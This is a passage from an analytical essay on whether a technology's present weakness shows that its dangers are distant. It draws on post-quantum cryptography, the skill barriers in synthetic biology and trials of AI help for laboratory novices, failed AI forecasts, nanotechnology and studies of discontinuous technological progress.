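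Either way, people who watched only the size of quantum computers would have missed it. In Mosca's inequality, z should be the time until the first successful attack of any kind. If the chance of a capable quantum computer within 15 years is 30%, and the chance of some other break in that time is 10%, the chance of at least one is 37%, assuming the two are independent. Few published estimates of z included the chance of another kind of break, and any particular value for it would have been hard to justify before 2026.

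Whitehouse said that the discovery should end any suggestion that the official deadlines are optional, and that it was no defence to argue that quantum computers "may never turn up". The discovery does not make a large quantum computer more likely, so sceptics such as Gutmann and Neuhaus may still be right about the hardware, but their doubts are no longer a sufficient reason to keep the old encryption.

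The value of y also changed. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had previously expected the move to take several years. Two rich companies that control their own software can do this more easily than a hospital. They could also set such a date only because NIST had begun looking for replacements ten years earlier, when quantum computers had barely factored 21. Some luck was involved, since NIST chose the new standards to resist quantum computers and nobody could be sure they would also escape weaknesses found by AI.

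## Bottlenecks that remain: synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists build genetic material to order instead of taking it from living things. Since 2002 the main security worry about their work has been that somebody could recreate a dangerous virus from its published genetic sequence. Making the DNA is only one of the steps required, and for years it improved much faster than the others.

Uneven progress of this kind is hard to judge from results alone. Suppose a bakery's mixer can make dough for 1,000 loaves a day, its oven can bake 100, and its van can deliver 400. The oven is the bottleneck, so the bakery sells 100 loaves a day, and a faster mixer would not raise sales. But an oven that could bake 1,000 would raise sales to 400 at once, because the mixer and the van already had spare capacity. Someone who knew only the daily sales could not tell how much capacity the other steps had.

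### Genomes built from scratch

In July 2002 three researchers at Stony Brook University reported that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence. Dawn gave the length of its genome, the full set of genetic instructions, as 7,741 letters. The synthetic bacterial genome that the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2010 had more than a million, according to Tucker, in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*

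| Year | Genome | Length in letters | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Poliovirus | 7,741 | Three researchers, two years |
| 2003 | A virus that infects only bacteria | about 5,400 | Two weeks |
| 2010 | A bacterium | over 1 million | A specialist team, after long trial and error |
| 2018 (published) | Horsepox, a relative of smallpox | comparable to smallpox's 185,000 | Mostly one research associate |

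After the synthesis of poliovirus, people immediately asked whether smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980, could be synthesised too. The Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Poliovirus* reported that most experts on bioterrorism thought it easier to get most dangerous agents from nature than to synthesise them. Smallpox and Ebola were the usual exceptions, but both would be significantly harder to synthesise than polio. Scientists interviewed for a news report in El Vaquero (2002) agreed that smallpox would be far more difficult, though several would no longer call it impossible. The Russian virologist Vadim Agol said it was possible in principle.

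These judgements have held up well. The experts said that large viruses were much harder but not out of reach, and researchers synthesized horsepox sixteen years later. But none of the experts gave a date, so a listener could take "far more difficult" to mean "far off". David Evans, the virologist who led the horsepox work, was among the first to warn the World Health Organization after 2002 that someone might recreate smallpox. Kushner reports in *A Pox on Us All* that the warnings had no effect.

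The length of synthetic genomes turned out to be a poor guide to when a synthetic poxvirus would appear. Between 2002 and 2010 the longest synthetic genome grew about 130-fold, doubling roughly every 14 months. On that trend, a genome as long as smallpox's was within reach by about 2007, and the bacterial genome of 2010 was more than five times as long. Yet the synthetic horsepox virus was not published until 2018. The trend is drawn in hindsight from only two points, and part of the delay may be that few people had any reason to build a poxvirus. But DNA synthesis was also not the slow step. In a report that Tucker quotes, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee, had described DNA synthesis as readily accessible but called turning DNA into a virus "somewhat of an art".

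In 2007, Gerald Epstein and three co-authors predicted that within ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to obtain it in another way. By 2017, specialists had shown that they could build a poxvirus, but this did not show that synthesis had become the easier way to obtain most viruses.

### The price of DNA

Carlson (2022) puts the price of a synthetic gene at $4 a letter in 2003, $0.35 in 2010 and $0.02 in 2017. The price fell 200-fold in 14 years, or about 32% a year. Between 2003 and 2014, the price of reading a letter of DNA fell about 31,000-fold, while the price of writing one fell about 27-fold.

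The price trend has been unclear since 2017. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* found four suppliers advertising entry prices of $0.07 to $0.15 per base in August 2026, all well above Carlson's last figure. The two sets of prices are not directly comparable, because an advertised price may cover a longer or more carefully checked product. One supplier, Elegen, cut its lowest advertised price from $0.15 in March 2025 to $0.07 in January 2026, so some prices are still falling. Carlson's update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), includes estimates for one newer kind of synthetic DNA that differ by a factor of 100. It also notes that nobody has released performance figures for a new synthesis machine since 2008.

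The price of synthetic DNA could even rise. A customer with a finished design needs only one copy of it, so lower prices do not necessarily bring sellers more money. Many companies have sold DNA below cost, and several went bankrupt. Carlson points out that nothing guarantees that the curve named after him will keep falling.

Even the steep fall up to 2017 changed less than it might seem to. Suppose a research project cost $200,000 in 2003, of which $40,000 went on 10,000 letters of DNA. At 2017 prices the DNA would cost $200 and the project $160,200, a saving of 20%. In general, if DNA makes up a share a of the cost and its price falls by a factor of s, the new cost as a fraction of the old is

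1 − a + a/s.

If DNA accounts for 20% of a project's original cost (a = 0.2), the total cost can never fall below 80% of the original, even if the DNA becomes free. DNA prices are therefore a bad measure of how accessible the whole project has become, unless DNA was most of the original cost.

### Skills that do not come with the DNA

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study biological weapons, argue that the bottlenecks are hands-on skill, organisation and production. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people can learn through practice or by working beside an expert but cannot fully write down. Vogel found that the poliovirus team relied on tricks learned over years in the laboratory, and that at one point the published instructions were not enough without them. In other interviews, summarised by NC State University, she found that even experienced specialists often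 had trouble repeating published results in their own fields.

The strongest historical evidence comes from the Soviet programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how one institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years.

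Smaller groups have had the same trouble with fewer resources. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with some trained scientists, tried for several years in the early 1990s to make biological weapons, but its attempts caused no known deaths. The cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that secrecy adds to the difficulty because members of a covert programme cannot freely share what they know. Secrecy also makes these programmes easy to disrupt. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, the prospect of an inspection or a police visit sometimes made people stop work, move equipment or destroy documents.

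This evidence better supports the claim that these bottlenecks delay bioweapons than the claim that they prevent them. Stepnogorsk eventually succeeded, and Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, stresses that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim that large-scale production could never happen. The Soviet factory's difficulties may also be a poor guide to contagious diseases, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person and its makers therefore needed a great deal of it. The evidence also comes from only a few cases, all from before cheap synthesis and AI.

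If Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are right, present weakness is more reassuring than the price of DNA suggests. People acquire tacit knowledge slowly and cannot download it, so a group without it today will probably still lack it next year. A project that needs a team for several years also gives the police more chances to notice, which supports premise 3. When several steps must all succeed, fixing one achieves little. Suppose a group needs five skills and has an independent 50% chance of mastering each. Its chance of mastering all five is about 3%, and making one certain raises this only to about 6%.

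A new aid could remove this reassurance if it raised the chance for each of the five skills from 50% to 80%, because the group's overall chance would then rise from about 3% to 33%. Modest improvements at every step can raise the overall chance far more than a large improvement at one. An AI system that can answer questions about any of the steps might therefore help such a group more than cheap DNA did, even if it helped only modestly with each, because cheap DNA greatly improved only one step.

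### Forecasts of de-skilling

Technologies can lose their need for tacit knowledge, a process that people in this debate call de-skilling. Tucker notes that several standard genetic engineering techniques passed from specialists to undergraduates, and even to advanced school pupils, within a few decades. But promises of de-skilling have often failed. Between 1925 and 1955, enthusiasts expected that amateur gardeners would soon breed new plants with X-rays and radium. X-rays and radium did yield new roses and orchids, but amateurs never took up the methods.

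In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) count de-skilling among five "myths" about the field, by which they mean misleading assumptions rather than outright falsehoods. They cite a student in a synthetic biology competition who gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. They also repeat an analogy that engineers build aircraft from standard parts, yet an ordinary member of the public cannot build one.

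The analogy is right about building planes, but people who can't build one can still fly by buying a ticket. De-skilling can happen in the same way, through services that do the difficult work for customers. These services also create an opportunity to check who the customers are, and policymakers were discussing closer oversight of DNA suppliers as early as 2002. In a related paper, Jefferson and colleagues acknowledged a tension in their own position. There is less to fear if tacit knowledge still matters, but the field's stated aim is to turn biology into engineering.

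Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, they say, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and this is the main point of disagreement. Many thousands of students learn routine laboratory work each year, which is good evidence that the basic skills are common, but not that they are enough for misuse.

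### Trials with novices

AI systems became very good at answering written questions about biology before anyone had tested whether they helped people in a laboratory. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the benchmarks that had expert scores.

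A laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave a much less striking result. It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus, using harmless materials. They had no human teacher, and the AI models had no safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

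Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed skilled forecasters and specialists beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. But one basic technique proved easier than expected, and more than half of the internet-only group and 69% of the AI group mastered it. That fits the claim of Jia and colleagues that basic skills can be learned quickly, while the low completion rates fit the view that the whole sequence is hard.

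So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The probability of finding no significant difference was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95% if AI made no difference, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Someone who had thought a doubling 50% likely should have lowered that only to about 40%, or slightly further because the AI group did a little worse.

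The results look somewhat better for AI when all the tasks are combined. A statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if much of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

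*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) changed the explanation for the trial's low success rate by reanalysing one task that required a plan worked out on a computer before any laboratory work. Participants' notebooks showed that, of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, and only 12 went on to succeed, which had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

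The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than 12 in 56, or 21%. If all 60 had started with a good plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because those who found a good plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, some of the apparent lack of tacit knowledge was bad advice from the AI, which developers can fix much faster than they can teach people laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

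The trial does not measure the worst case, because it involved only novices, and a trained biologist could spot wrong advice that a novice would follow. But participants also had help that someone working alone in secret would not, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials and let them practise the steps as separate tasks.

Machines may also take over some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench (2026)* reports that an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully carried out a standard procedure. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments with DNA and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, repaired some faults and interpreted some results, and it did not work with living cells. The laboratory reduces the skill its user needs, but mainly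 because skilled staff have done their work in advance.

### When the slowest step can change

If people can work on all the steps of a technology at once, the distance to the finished technology is the longest of the distances for its steps:

D = max(D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ).

Suppose a dangerous technology needs three steps, of which one is ready now, one is 3 years away and one, a matter of manual skill, is 20 years away. The technology is then 20 years away, and a breakthrough in either of the first two steps would not bring it closer. A machine that replaced the manual skill and was 2 years from completion would cut the wait to 3 years. Someone who gave such a machine a 30% chance of being ready within five years should put the chance of danger within five years at about 30%, even though 20 years is still the single most likely figure.

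People who reason from present weakness should therefore identify the slowest step first, then ask what could speed it up, replace it or provide a way round it. Plutonium, for example, provided a way round for physicists who doubted that they could separate uranium. The evidence from critics of de-skilling makes hands-on skill a much better candidate for the slowest step than the price of DNA, which is a good reason to worry less while that skill stays scarce. But this evidence cannot show how long the scarcity will last, because the historical cases all come from before AI systems could advise beginners or run laboratory instruments.

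The second part requires measuring the slow step repeatedly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends watching what scientists can actually do with AI tools in the laboratory, and her opponents also want better tests. But testing is slow. The novices finished their trial in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. The reanalysis that traced many of the failures to bad advice came nine months later, when newer models had already stopped making some of the mistakes. A government that waits for a positive result from a trial like this loses that much warning time.

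## Where weakness was a good guide, and how fairly the cases are chosen

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known attempt to use history against the argument from present weakness. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was answering people who thought it was too early to work on the dangers of AI. He argued that they were waiting for a clear signal that would never come.

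His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone leave without embarrassment, and he expects no event in AI to do the same. If he is right, premise 3 is doubtful, because a warning sign is useful only if people act on it.

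His historical claim concerns premise 2. He writes that important technologies have very often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to the scientists closest to them. His main examples are Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939. He also believes Fermi put usable nuclear power fifty years away in 1940, but he admits he did not keep the source, so this example should carry little weight.

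Yudkowsky concedes that people who called a technology "decades away" were often right, as they were about flight when it was still decades off. But he thinks that someone who says "fifty years" usually means only that they cannot see how to do it, and that they would say the same two years before the breakthrough. If so, people are about as likely to make the forecast when the breakthrough is near as when it is far off, and a listener learns almost nothing from it about the timing.

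Part of his explanation is that a technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it, but most experts are outside that group and judge the difficulty by what they know themselves. In December 1942, a physicist who had not heard of Fermi's measurements could honestly have said that a chain reaction was far off while one was already running in Fermi's pile. This explanation is less persuasive where the leading groups publish their measurements, as most makers of solar modules do with prices.

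Yudkowsky also doubted that confident sceptics had any model behind their dates. At a conference where most of a panel of leading AI researchers agreed that general AI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other said that programs would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50% and 60%, and within months one reached about 70%. Programs passed 80% in 2019, around when the two years ran out.

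The silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. He asked for the least impressive feat, so the answer had to lie at the edge of what the researchers could predict, where even a good forecaster would hesitate. Parents can be certain that their baby will not be a surgeon in two years without knowing which words she will still not have learned.

Yudkowsky has better evidence in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it within 121 years, while those asked about every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The first group had already estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may explain some of the gap. Still, an estimate that moves by 77 years after a small change in the question cannot be well founded.

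A reader on the website MetaFilter made the serious objection that *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* offered a couple of anecdotes without asking how typical they were. Suppose experts begin discussing a technology fifty years before it arrives, and say every year that it is more than five years away. They are right for 45 years and wrong for the last five. Someone collecting wrong predictions by sceptics could find plenty from the last five years before each technology arrived, even if sceptics were right 90% of the time, but would find none about technologies that never arrived.

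### Thinking machines by 1978

Another MetaFilter reader thought AI's history was the opposite of what Yudkowsky described, because people had been predicting AI within ten years since before the reader was born. The early record supports this. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

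The British mathematician I. J. Good went further and predicted machines that would design better machines, until people no longer needed to work on science. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced Good's forecasts to their original sources.

| Year of forecast | Good's guess for the arrival of such a machine | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 13 to 30 |
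| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1970 | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 14 to 34 |

Good's central guess was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970, so after eleven years of research he thought the machine was no closer. A forecaster who always guessed about 20 years would have a similar record. Good did at least give a range, and he revised it.

The field as a whole was less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The most sceptical group was right, since no such computer existed by 2022.

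Some famous failed predictions are less bad than they look. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in handling rough terrain, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Doubtful quotations therefore appear in collections of failed alarms as well as in collections of failed dismissals, where the favourite line from Newcomb has no known source.

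### What the sceptics could see

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) considered how fast early AI was improving as well as how weak it was. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a reduced chessboard. Nine years later, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full one. The program Simon had written with two colleagues lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Other researchers had predicted that machines would prove interesting theorems about numbers by 1963, and that date had passed too.

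Dreyfus thought these programs lacked three human abilities: noticing things at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental in a problem, and tolerating ambiguity until the context resolves it. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already given a good example of the last ability. To translate "the box was in the pen", you have to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen. A computer with only a dictionary and a grammar cannot choose between the two meanings of "pen". American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation by then, and Dreyfus considered it the clearest failure in the field.

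Chess had a different obstacle, and anyone could have estimated its size. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, gives 30⁴ or 810,000 lines of play. Looking eight moves ahead gives about 656 billion. A program that examined every line would need to run 900 times as fast to look two moves further, which would take about 20 years if computers doubled in speed every two years. Better methods let programs skip most of the lines, but the number left still grew exponentially with depth. Simon could have done this calculation in 1957, and it should have made him doubt his ten-year forecast.

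In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed the same explosion of possibilities for disappointments across the field. Based on his report, the government decided to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities. Lighthill had identified a real obstacle, but the government's decision also depended on a judgement about how long the obstacle would last. The government restored the funding in the 1980s.

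Sceptics of artificial general intelligence could tell that something was missing but not how long it would take to find. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, said in 1977 that general intelligence would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first. He guessed between five and 500 years. That range is too wide to be useful for planning, but it was an honest estimate of how long the missing discoveries would take.

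It was also hard to know in 1965 that Dreyfus deserved a hearing. He was an outsider to the field, and *AI prediction case study 2* finds that computer scientists had many good reasons to reject his paper at the time, although rejecting it was a mistake. The few signs that the paper was good included his detailed knowledge of current programs and his willingness to make claims that experiments could test. Some of those claims failed. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it. In 1967 a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat Dreyfus.

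Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics of Dreyfus's 1965 paper, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. That seems fair for the methods of the 1960s, when programmers wrote out rules for the computer to follow. But Dreyfus also concluded that further progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and the systems that later learned to recognise images and translate text run on digital computers. He made a much stronger case that AI's goals were far off than that digital computers could never reach them.

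### The first-step fallacy

Simon and Good made the opposite error to false reassurance by taking early success as a sign that the rest would soon follow. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits Bar-Hillel with naming this the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus compares it to climbing a hill and concluding that anyone who keeps going will reach the sky.

The fallacy is tempting because people usually solve the easy parts of a problem first. Bar-Hillel observed this in translation, where researchers had solved many problems quickly and the "few" that remained were the hard ones. Suppose a project has ten parts, of which the first takes a week and each later part takes twice as long as the one before. After 127 weeks, or about two and a half years, the team has finished seven parts but done only 12% of the work. The last three parts will take another 896 weeks, or about 17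 years, though a visitor who saw that seven parts were finished might expect the rest to take a year.

A first success is still some evidence. It can show that a thing is possible, as the first flight did, and it is reasonable to be more hopeful afterwards. But to infer from it that the goal is near, one needs to know how much work remains and how fast people are doing it. One needs to know the same things to infer from present weakness that the goal is far off, so the first-step fallacy and the careless use of premise 2 both come from judging distance without that knowledge.

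Dreyfus eventually overused his own point. In 2012, he wrote in the abstract of *A History of First Step Fallacies* that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. That same year, a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the present period of rapid progress. Dreyfus had said much the same in 1965 and been right for decades, which is the pattern Yudkowsky describes.

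### Machines that copy themselves

Nanotechnology is a different example of sceptics being right for decades. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. He warned that if they escaped and lived off natural materials, they might consume the living world, a disaster that became known as "grey goo".

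Self-copying was central to both the promise and the danger. A machine that places a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, which contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. But if the machine consists of a billion atoms, it can copy itself in a second. After a minute of doubling there would be about 10¹⁸ machines, which together could assemble the 12 grams in under a thousandth of a second.

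Forty years later, nobody has built an assembler. An early success might have misled people. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. But they worked near absolute zero, with atoms that hardly react with anything, so they had not begun on the hard part, making chosen chemical bonds one after another.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that no machine could control every atom near a reaction. He said it would need many tiny fingers, and there would be no room for them. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would also stick to whatever they held. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, already build molecules precisely without them. Smalley answered that enzymes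 need water, so they cannot make most of the materials Drexler had in mind.

Smalley was right that Drexler could not describe a tested sequence of steps from existing chemistry to an assembler. But Smalley claimed more than he could show. Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so at least one working design exists, much as birds showed that flight was possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council took a middle position, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurate such manufacturing might become. An outsider in the 1980s and 1990s could therefore know that a method was missing and reasonably expect a long wait, but could not know that assemblers would never be built.

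Drexler revised his account of the danger in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no need for free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A tabletop factory could do the work better, and its parts would be useless outside it. Somebody would have to build the dangerous kind on purpose. This new argument was about which machines people would want, so it would hold even if molecular manufacturing arrived tomorrow. The grey goo alarm was therefore doubtful for two separate reasons, only one of which had to do with present weakness.

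### Which forecasts people remember

Both sides in these debates can cite many examples. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists technologies that experts wrongly expected soon, including hydrogen cars, moon bases, cures for cancer, delivery drones and self-driving cars (in both 1958 and 2016). Several of these technologies have since arrived in some places. The predictions were wrong about timing, but a sceptic who called the technologies impossible would also have been wrong.

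People rarely collect dull forecasts that came true. A chemist who said in 1990 that assemblers would not exist by 2000 was right, but there has been little reason to quote her. Even deliberate collections can be lopsided. Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead, with no visible difference between experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed. But Muehlhauser found that about 70% of 65 individual forecasts from the same line of research came from three sources: a few AI pioneers, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. Researchers who knew different people might have found different forecasts.

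A simple way to reduce bias in choosing cases is to pick the forecasters before looking at how they did. Holden Karnofsky did this on his blog, Cold Takes, when he examined the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because he vaguely remembered that people called them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he didn't look for writers with especially good or bad records.

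### How often progress jumps

Present weakness is poor evidence that a risk is distant if technologies often leap ahead of their past trends. The research group AI Impacts has tried to count such leaps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group collected around ninety suggestions of sudden progress. It eventually studied 38 trends in about 21 areas.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any reasonable continuation of it.

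AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) found that 20 of the 38 trends it examined contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Only ten events produced large, robust jumps, which appeared in 12 of the trends. Five of these events are listed below.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
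| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

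*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how each jump came about, and observers could have foreseen at least one of them. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to start faster to go further. To cross the Atlantic it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft to have made the crossing flew at a few hundred. The record for crossing speed was therefore bound to jump once rockets had the range. Observers could have predicted this from the speed of rockets, but not from transatlantic records alone, which included no rockets until 1957.

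Superconductors were much harder to predict. Physicists took a successful 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 kelvin above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached about that limit, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. A sceptic in 1985 could have cited both a slow trend and a respected theory.

The size of a jump also depends on what one measures and which past trend one compares it with. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched the same year, was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend. It would have been about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate.

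AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it warns that its figures are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump as large as ten years, including the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the energy of particle accelerators. Computers took much longer to overtake people at chess than Simon expected, but anyone who tracked the ratings had plenty of notice.

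These numbers can help in judging how reassuring weakness should be. In the earlier example, an observer started with a 20% chance of danger within ten years, gave equal weight to gradual progress and a threshold, and ended at about 12%. If the observer instead puts the chance of a threshold at 32%, the share of trends with a large, robust jump, the result is just under 10%. A trend picked at random would probably have a lower chance of such a jump, which would make weakness more reassuring. But a jump somewhere in a long history is not quite the same as a threshold just before the danger, so the 32% is only a rough starting point.

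### How accurate long-range forecasts are

Studies of forecasts would test premise 2 most directly if they included enough forecasts of the right kind. In Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts for 2020, the 81 statements scored 0.76 on average, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. In an earlier review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of the rest. The review suggested that computing had a steady trend that forecasters could already see in 1967.

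Almost all of the 81 statements predicted that something would exist. Only about five predicted that something, such as laser weapons or battery-driven battlefield vehicles, would not. One of the five, that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, looks plainly wrong. The study therefore tests whether enthusiasts were right, and sceptics' record would need a separate test. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, though they consider such misses just as serious as false predictions, since a country could face a weapon it had never prepared for.

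They mention one small study with a better balance. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the predictions had proved right. That is a good result, but 18 predictions are far too few to estimate how often confident dismissals fail.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a disappointing search for better evidence, carried out for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their performance hard to judge, because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50%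 confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%.

A forecaster can also score well by choosing easy questions. Comparing her forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, would correct for this, but Muehlhauser found that this was seldom possible. He paid the team that had done one of the more transparent earlier studies to produce a new one on long-range forecasts, and found those results hard to learn from too.

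### The study that would settle the rate of error

To find out how often weakness misleads people, researchers would have to choose technologies without knowing how they turned out. They might list every technology that engineering journals discussed as a possible danger in 1960, then do the same for 1970 and 1980. One group, seeing only documents from the year of the list, would record how weak each technology was, how fast it was improving and whether anyone had measured a limiting quantity. A second group would then establish whether each technology became dangerous within ten, twenty or thirty years. The results would give the likelihood ratio of weakness, both overall and for technologies with steady trends, known thresholds or missing discoveries.

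If 5% of weak technologies become dangerous within ten years, researchers would need a sample of about 460 to estimate that share to within two percentage points. A few famous cases, such as flight, the atomic bomb and early AI, are too small a sample, and people know about them largely because somebody's forecast was memorably wrong. They are much better evidence of how the inference fails than of how often it fails.

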